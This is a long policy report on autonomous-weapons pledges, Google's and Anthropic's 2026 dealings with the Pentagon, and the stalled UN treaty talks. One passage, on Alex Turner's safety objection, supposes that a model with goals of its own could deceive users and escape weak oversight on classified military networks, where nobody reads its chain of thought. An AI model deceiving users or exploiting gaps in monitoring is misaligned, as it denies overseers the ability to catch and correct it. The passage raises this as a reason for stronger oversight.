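The lack of monitoring also makes it hard to tell how well the pledge has worked. A famous signatory who joined a drone contest would make the news, but a professor who turned down a defence grant because of the pledge would probably go unreported. The documented cases therefore probably make the pledge look less effective than it has been.

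### Google changes its principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a signatory of the pledge, explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights (Fortune, 2025). Google replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). The privacy group EPIC said that Google had broken its promise and called the new language vague (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

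Google abandoned a promise in its own principles, not the 2018 pledge. The old principles covered all weapons, including ones that people aim and fire. The pledge covers only autonomous weapons, so Hassabis could keep it under either the old principles or the new ones. The old principles may also have been weaker than they sounded, because injury is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model. Google could perhaps have sold one to the Pentagon without removing anything from them.

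Much of Google's military work since then also falls outside the pledge. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That December the Pentagon launched an internal chatbot service that runs on Google's Gemini models, and in March 2026 Google began supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work. People may object to this work, but it isn't evidence that Google helped build a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself.

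### The classified contract of April 2026

The harder case is Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google confirmed the agreement on 28 April 2026, a day after more than 580 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse such work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers.

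The contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful military decisions, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, and the government can ask it to adjust the model's safety settings. Classified networks have no connection to the internet, so Google cannot see what anyone asks Gemini to do. The employees had argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such uses only by refusing classified work. Even if the Pentagon follows the wording exactly, the contract would allow an autonomous weapon with "appropriate" oversight, which is a vague standard, and the pledge makes no such exception.

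Google says it is proud to be one of many companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). A spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Critics replied that such commitments rest on contract language that is not legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

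Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the contract, has made the fullest case that it conflicts with the pledge. DeepMind itself signed in 2018, as did Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In his July 2026 essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner answers the defence that failing to prohibit autonomous weapons is different from supporting them by writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The signatories are building the best AI they can for the Pentagon, which openly wants autonomous weapons, and their company has given up any right to refuse a particular use. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group.

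This argument is partly persuasive. Nobody has shown that Gemini selects targets for any weapon, so it would be too strong to call the pledge broken. But a promise not to support something normally includes some effort to avoid supporting it, and Google agreed to terms under which DeepMind's leaders cannot find out whether they are keeping their promise. Turner thinks a signatory in this position should explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, admit to no longer holding it, or resign. The first two would require little of the signatories and would at least tell everyone else what they now think they promised.

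According to Turner, Hassabis told staff that the AI principles "haven't changed", and that the test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that this test is not a principle, because people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later. He also rejects the idea that working with democratic governments means accepting whatever terms they propose. His 25-page counterproposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control but allowed missile defence. A seven-member body under the chief scientist would have reviewed contracts, and if executives overruled it, the company's AI staff would have learned of it from a yearly report. Hassabis referred the proposal to his policy staff, and Turner never heard their verdict. Turner warns that readers cannot verify his characterisations, and his account gives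 only one side of private conversations. He admits that the Pentagon would probably have refused his terms, but Google could then have declined the contract.

### Why people left

Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over similar terms, but stayed at Google when it signed the contract. He left in August 2026. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge, but conceded that no public information connects his departure to the contract. Dean said that he and three colleagues wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up, and that Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep them. His departure is therefore weak evidence that the pledge influenced anyone.

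Others left explicitly because of military work. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. Biddle contrasts her with the AI researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity.

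Turner's objections fall on both sides of that contrast. His campaign inside Google began with anger at killings by US immigration officers and the company's sales to their agencies, the kind of harm AI ethics advocates put first. But he is also a safety researcher, and he had a safety objection to the contract. One of the best ways to catch an AI deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's researchers cannot do this on a classified network, and the military may not have anyone trained to do it. A model with goals of its own would face weak oversight there while having access to powerful people and infrastructure. Liguori's objection is a reason to refuse the contract even if Gemini does exactly what officers tell it to do. Turner's safety objection adds the risk that it might not, even when every order is lawful and humane.

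Protests in 2026 achieved less than those in 2018. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Google signed an agreement with it despite the protest letter. Nolan (2026) reported in May that some of DeepMind's British staff had responded by starting a campaign for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory. A union would give them some of the leverage that the pledge lacked.

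### The drone-swarm contest

Google did turn down one project much closer to what the pledge forbids. The Pentagon was offering $100 million in prizes for software that lets a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry had advanced, but the company withdrew on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The company cited a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on projects where its models are most effective (BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*). If the ethics review led to the withdrawal, Google still had a limit in practice a year after it deleted its written one. But such a review can stop only projects Google knows about, and Google would not know if an officer used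 Gemini for a similar purpose on a classified network.

Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported in February, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing in the same contest. Musk had signed the 2015 letter, the 2017 founders' letter and the pledge, and he sat on the Future of Life Institute's board in 2018. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* presents the companies' entry as a reversal of everything he had signed.

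Whether the work of Musk's companies breaks the pledge depends on what the software does. A program that turns the spoken word "left" into steering commands for fifty drones does not select any targets. But according to The Decoder, later phases of the contest include target acquisition and ultimately engagement. If a commander could tell the swarm to attack enemy soldiers in a valley and the drones then picked out the people, they would be autonomous weapons of the kind the pledge describes, but not if the commander had to approve each person as a target. The public descriptions do not show whether the commander would have to give that approval, or how far Musk's companies got.

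SpaceX is not listed as a signatory, but Musk signed as its founder and chief executive, and the pledge covers development as well as use. He would find it hard to argue that he did not support his company's work on such a swarm. Of the documented cases, this comes closest to a plain breach, though the evidence does not prove one. In October 2026 he was due to join a Pentagon project on the future of warfare, separate from the Pentagon's new command for autonomous weapons, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Elon Musk joins Pentagon project to study the future of warfare*. This more recent role is less clearly a breach, because studying future wars does not by itself violate the pledge.

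Even full compliance would have had a limited effect, because the Pentagon did not need Google or Musk. OpenAI and Palantir, which are not among the signatory organisations, also advanced in the contest. The pledge's drafters had warned that one group acting alone could start an arms race, and a promise that binds only volunteers cannot prevent that. They presented the pledge as a stopgap, with such laws "currently being absent". Tegmark made a similar argument in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He said that people's safety and rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy", and called on lawmakers to write such limits into law.

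## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US military

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was already an important military supplier before its dispute with the Pentagon. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

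In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, traded draft contract language for three months. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract.

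A quarrel about Venezuela was also straining relations. US forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, reportedly with some help from Claude, and an Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use of Claude.

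Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

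The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though the department itself would keep using Claude for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

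### The company's reason

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained the limit on weapons by writing that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He was objecting to the use of present systems rather than to autonomous weapons in principle. He added that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that partially autonomous ones like those in Ukraine were vital to the defence of democracy. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted. That offer would be hard to reconcile with the 2018 pledge, which covers development as well as use.

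Amodei also argued that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied upon to show the critical judgment of professional troops. This resembles Human Rights Watch's example of a soldier who holds fire when children are playing with toy guns. But Amodei again described a problem that somebody might solve, saying that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". He was stricter about mass domestic surveillance, objecting to it in principle as "incompatible with democratic values" however well the software worked.

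Amodei also said in an interview that constitutional protections depend on soldiers who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons would not provide this protection. Better software would not remove this worry. Human-rights campaigners make much the same argument about dictators. Amodei may have had this partly in mind when he asked for "proper oversight", but it was not the reason he gave for refusing.

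The company's position therefore overlaps with the campaign's for now, but the overlap might end if Claude came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The campaign holds that no technical improvement can make it right for a machine to decide to kill. Anthropic's limit was also fairly narrow, covering weapons that take people out of the loop "entirely", so it would apparently have let Claude suggest targets for an officer to approve. The dispute was about a possible future use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

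### What the other suppliers accepted

A condition in one company's contract works only if the customer cannot easily buy elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said it had secured everything Anthropic wanted and more, with red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points out that OpenAI's answer to a government breach was that it could end the contract. A supplier would need some courage to do that after what had just happened to Anthropic. Amodei, a competitor, told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater".

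Google's April contract also mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance but gave the company no veto. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company considered unsafe, but it could not stop the military from trying those uses with another company's model. A treaty or national law would apply to the military whichever company supplied the model.

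### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the military uses AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth made the same argument more angrily, accusing "unelected tech executives" of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The argument is a good one, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and the next company to attach conditions might have much worse values than Anthropic's. Campaigners for a treaty also want governments to set the rules for these weapons.

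The department also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line, which would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack. He wanted a partner for autonomous systems "who's not going to wig out in the middle", as quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the department in court, made the argument in more measured terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

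Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could change suppliers, but they still disagreed about whether it could also punish a company for refusing.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little, although military leaders could still object on principle to a supplier having a veto.

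But "human involvement" can be limited to the decision to launch a weapon. US policy on these weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the department last updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way as the campaigners do, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, this does not require a person to approve each target. A commander can assess the area, judge that the weapon will comply with the law of war and launch it, after which it may select and attack targets by itself. Anthropic's limit excluded this kind of weapon, even though a person decides to launch it.

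The directive is also department policy, not a statute. Congress has not prohibited autonomous weapons, but it requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. "All lawful uses" would therefore have included fully autonomous weapons, as long as each attack complied with the law of war. Amodei made a similar point about surveillance, saying that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

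### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The designation before her was made under a 2010 law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, but the company showed that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government then argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of 4 March. She set the designation aside and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

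On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, even for good reasons. He reasoned that even if Anthropic has no kill switch, it shapes each new version of Claude in training, and the department cannot use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

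Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for subversive and deceptive acts, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to it. The exclusion remains in effect until the court agrees. Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. But if Katsas's reading stands, any company that writes a limit on them into a military contract will risk being excluded as well as losing the contract.

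### Who backed Anthropic

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists many supporting briefs in the appeal, from a fairly varied group of filers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities. Others came from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, from free-speech groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, from Catholic theologians and ethicists, from 149 former judges, and from former heads of the armed services and technology trade associations. Thayer filed the only brief for the department.

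Not all of these groups objected to autonomous weapons. In her first ruling, in March, Lin noted that briefs had warned of a chilling effect on "open discussion about important topics in AI safety", according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that seventeen former US officials who supported a rehearing in October warned that the appeal ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Someone could share both worries and still want the Pentagon to build autonomous weapons. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Stop Killer Robots is on the list of filers. They may have seen the case as a dispute over American procurement, or found it awkward to defend a company that expected autonomous weapons to become useful.

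The surveillance issue probably widened support for Anthropic. Civil-liberties groups had opposed mass surveillance long before Claude existed, and many AI ethics advocates share that concern. But not everyone worried about catastrophic risk was pleased with the company. Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised Amodei's statement. Another commenter opposed mass surveillance of people in any country, not only of Americans, but complained that the critics often ignored the hard trade-offs Anthropic faced.

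### From a contract to a law

Max Tegmark's view that such limits belong in law also answers Hegseth fairly well, because if Congress sets the limit, elected politicians have made the decision and no company executive has a veto. Others reached the same conclusion that week from different starting points. A letter to congressional committees argued that protecting Americans' constitutional rights was the job of Congress, and that no private company should be "the last line of defense", according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Castro (2026), writing for a technology-policy think tank partly funded by corporations, also argued for congressional action in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*.

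On 17 March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act*, which would bar the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct mass surveillance at home, or carry out lethal autonomous strikes that no human has authorised (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026). The defence secretary could temporarily waive the rule on autonomous weapons, according to Modern Action, and the bill was still in committee at the end of August. Senator Adam Schiff was drafting similar legislation.

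A provision in the annual defence bill had better prospects, because Congress passes that bill every year. Senator Mark Kelly added one in June to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

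The law's effect would depend on its wording. Slotkin's office says that humans would authorise "when and how" autonomous weapons fire. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for soldiers in a valley for two hours has arguably already done that. If this counts as authorisation, the law would add little to Directive 3000.09, except that the Pentagon could no longer change the rule by itself. If a person had to approve each target, the law would go further than Anthropic's contract did, because it would bind the military whichever company's software it used. It would not stop other countries' armed forces from building the weapons.

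## Why the United Nations talks stalled, 2014 to October 2026

Only an international agreement could do that, and by October 2026 governments had been discussing one in Geneva for more than twelve years. The CCW's parties began in May 2014 with informal meetings, where engineers and lawyers briefed diplomats and governments did not have to reach any agreement. The Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 governments adopted its eleven guiding principles, accepting that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but they took on no new obligations.

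Campaigners hoped for more from the CCW's review conference in December 2021, but its decision only kept the group of experts at work, according to the text quoted in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, attributes the lack of progress to objections from several countries, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel.

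Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass nonbinding resolutions by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Russia voted against it and explained its vote, according to UN records. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Guterres repeated the deadline in a report the following year. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* explains that the report also encouraged the General Assembly to take up the subject alongside the CCW, because every country has a seat in the Assembly. In autumn 2025, 156 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution asking the group of experts to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation".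 Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the resolution.

The group was by then working from a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 countries called this text a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later 76 did, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign. On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

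### How the draft lost its details

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Most delegations supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington also formally asked at least six governments to back its position on the text. According to a Washington Post account summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats then went through the text for about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each side had about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post relied partly on three unnamed sources, but about a dozen governments publicly complained about the deletions the following week, so there is little doubt about the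 general outline.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The omissions matter because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can't judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, and investigators can't find out afterwards why a weapon hit a school if it left no usable record. The Post reports that the two delegations also removed a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

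The group kept a definition, a statement that "control and human judgment" are needed to comply with the law, and the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It did not adopt the campaign's word "meaningful". An earlier draft had "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and delegates debated the meaning of that phrase at length, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). UNODA's official programme for the final session included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

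In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental" a few days later, at a preparatory meeting for the November review conference, but Austria told the meeting that the result was well below its expectations. An automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is the best single record of what governments wanted that autumn. On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

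### What the main powers wanted

The United States proposed several more years of talks, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. It wanted the talks to produce something like guidelines, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that its position had hardened over the previous six months. The shift had begun earlier. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024, and said that the new one might lead to global governance of the technology. The opposition to a treaty predates the Trump administration, since President Biden's diplomats also rejected binding rules in 2021 and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

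Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons had large advantages which could reduce harm to civilians. It agreed that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology, saying that countries live in "different security realities". Israel stressed that the agreed text did not settle what kind of document should follow. Turkey went further, saying for the record that the group's work should never become the basis of a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript of the last session.

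China said little beyond supporting the development of rules within the CCW and expecting a mandate that everyone could accept, which commits it to almost nothing. The United Kingdom wanted to preserve the consensus and find a way forward with broad support. It did not join an Irish-led call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, and had earlier argued that existing law is enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. France, Germany and Italy joined the call. France wanted to ban completely autonomous weapons and regulate those with some autonomous functions, though it told the September meeting that it would work on any mandate that could win consensus.

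Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the effort to start negotiations, and all three wanted a binding protocol. Singapore took a middle position. It called a binding treaty the "gold standard" but thought a premature one without the countries that make and operate the weapons would hardly be effective.

### Two tiers and the Red Cross proposal

Nearly everyone who wants a treaty now wants the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they disagree about what to prohibit. The September report rules out weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which are already illegal. Spain was pleased that the report had two tiers, while Cuba regretted that it did not. Both reactions make sense, because the report includes a tier of prohibitions but bans almost nothing that was still legal.

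The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons and unpredictable ones. The ICRC (2026) would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A farmhouse becomes a military objective when soldiers start firing from it and stops being one when they leave, so a machine would have to track events inside the house to determine whether an attack was allowed.

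Under these rules, a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles, and a drone could search for radars by itself. The drone could presumably also search for crewed tanks, because the tank is the target, but it couldn't chase the crew after they climbed out. The proposal would therefore let armies keep many of their most expensive autonomous weapons but ban the cheap ones that hunt people. According to the ICRC, both of its prohibitions had broad support during the talks, yet neither was in the final text. Its delegate told the September meeting that governments should settle such points in negotiations instead of using them as a reason for delay. The delegate then said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished, to discourage anyone from renewing it.

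### The consensus rule

The group of experts, the yearly meetings and the review conferences adopt decisions without a vote, and only if no party objects. One delegation can therefore block a report, a budget or a new mandate, which is why 70 of the 128 parties could not start negotiations.

The rule also affects what goes into a text long before anyone uses a veto. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) begins with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". On the last night in September, anyone could therefore still reopen a paragraph that delegates had provisionally accepted in December. Governments that badly wanted a report had to accept deletions, because those that could do without one had little reason to give way. Delegates kept the talks going in September by cutting most of the detail from the text.

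The CCW also required consensus in 1995, when it banned blinding lasers, and in 2003, when it adopted its most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. The rule stops a treaty only when a country objects. Majority voting would have produced negotiations by now and perhaps a protocol, but it could not have made the objectors join, since each party chooses which protocols to accept. The consensus rule explains well why there is no treaty at all, but not why the United States and Russia do not want one.

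Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention as a way forward. Under that article, a majority of the parties, if it includes at least eighteen, can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. Seventy parties would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so the objectors could probably block it there.

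### Disagreement over definitions

For years governments could not agree on how to define lethal autonomous weapons, and China's definition was the most awkward. Its 2018 position paper gave them five characteristics: they are lethal, work without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. China said that year that it would support a ban on using such weapons, but this would have restricted it very little, because hardly any army would want a weapon it could not switch off.

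The September text is much broader. Before the group adopted it, the chair read out an interpretation, according to the United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, the definition depends on what a system is capable of, not what its makers designed it for. A weapon sent against a particular enemy formation that soldiers have already picked out may fall outside the definition, but a weapon that is given only a category, such as tanks, and selects which tanks to attack falls inside it. A commander who sends a drone into a valley to look for enemy soldiers would therefore be using an autonomous weapon, but a commander who had already identified the platoon there might not be.

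All 128 parties accepted this text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so China, Russia and the United States did too. Opposition did not weaken afterwards, as it should have if definitions had been the main obstacle. The American delegate praised the definition as a long-sought advance and asked for more years of discussion. In October, according to Kitson's *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (2026), a Russian foreign ministry official, Oleg Postnikov, was still arguing that governments must agree on terms first and that talks stall because "artificial intelligence" has no agreed meaning. That objection is weak because the text defines weapons by what they can do and would apply to one with no AI in it.

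Some real disagreement remains, because defining autonomous weapons does not settle which of them to ban. China could agree to the September definition and still argue that only weapons nobody can switch off should be banned. Norway acknowledged that governments had not yet worked out the limits of acceptable autonomy. But delegates would normally settle those limits in negotiations, which the objectors don't want to begin.

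### The claim that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia, India and Turkey all argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Their argument has considerable merit, because an attacker who kills civilians indiscriminately breaks the law whatever the weapon, and a government that ignores the present rules may well ignore new ones too. In den Bosch, as quoted by ThePrint, argued for the other side that the law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, not on machines.

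The events of September make the claim that existing duties are sufficient look less convincing. If they are sufficient, writing down what they imply should be harmless, and they fairly clearly imply that soldiers should know what their weapons will do. Yet Brazil complained that the final text did not even recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The delegations that cut the references to predictability and reliability seem to have wanted to keep their freedom to interpret the old law, as well as to avoid new law. Russia came close to saying so when it asked for the methods of human control to be left to each state.

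A government could have honest reasons for this. "Predictable" is a vague word, and a lawyer might worry that a court or a hostile neighbour would use it against a lawful weapon. Turkey also pointed out that countries have different legal obligations. Turkey, the United States, India and Israel never joined the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. The word "must" in the September report could look to them like a way to bind them to rules they had declined. Turkey accepted the word only on the understanding that it described each state's existing duties.

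The claim that existing law is enough is partly sincere, but governments use it more to defend their position than to reach it. Existing law also forbade indiscriminate attacks with landmines and cluster munitions, but most countries later decided that they needed specific bans.

### Military usefulness

Armed forces have mostly given up weapons that they could manage without, such as blinding lasers and poison gas. Gas can drift back over the troops who release it, and masks protect an enemy who expects it. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because they are expected to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, without a pilot for each drone. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), by the AI researcher Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues, expresses the fear that these weapons make it politically easier to start a war. It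 nevertheless doubts that a complete ban is feasible, given their military value, and turns to narrower regulation.

Recent experience with landmines supports them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 all five decided to leave it because they thought they might need the mines against a Russian invasion. They presumably still thought mines were as harmful to civilians as before, but they now expected them to be more useful.

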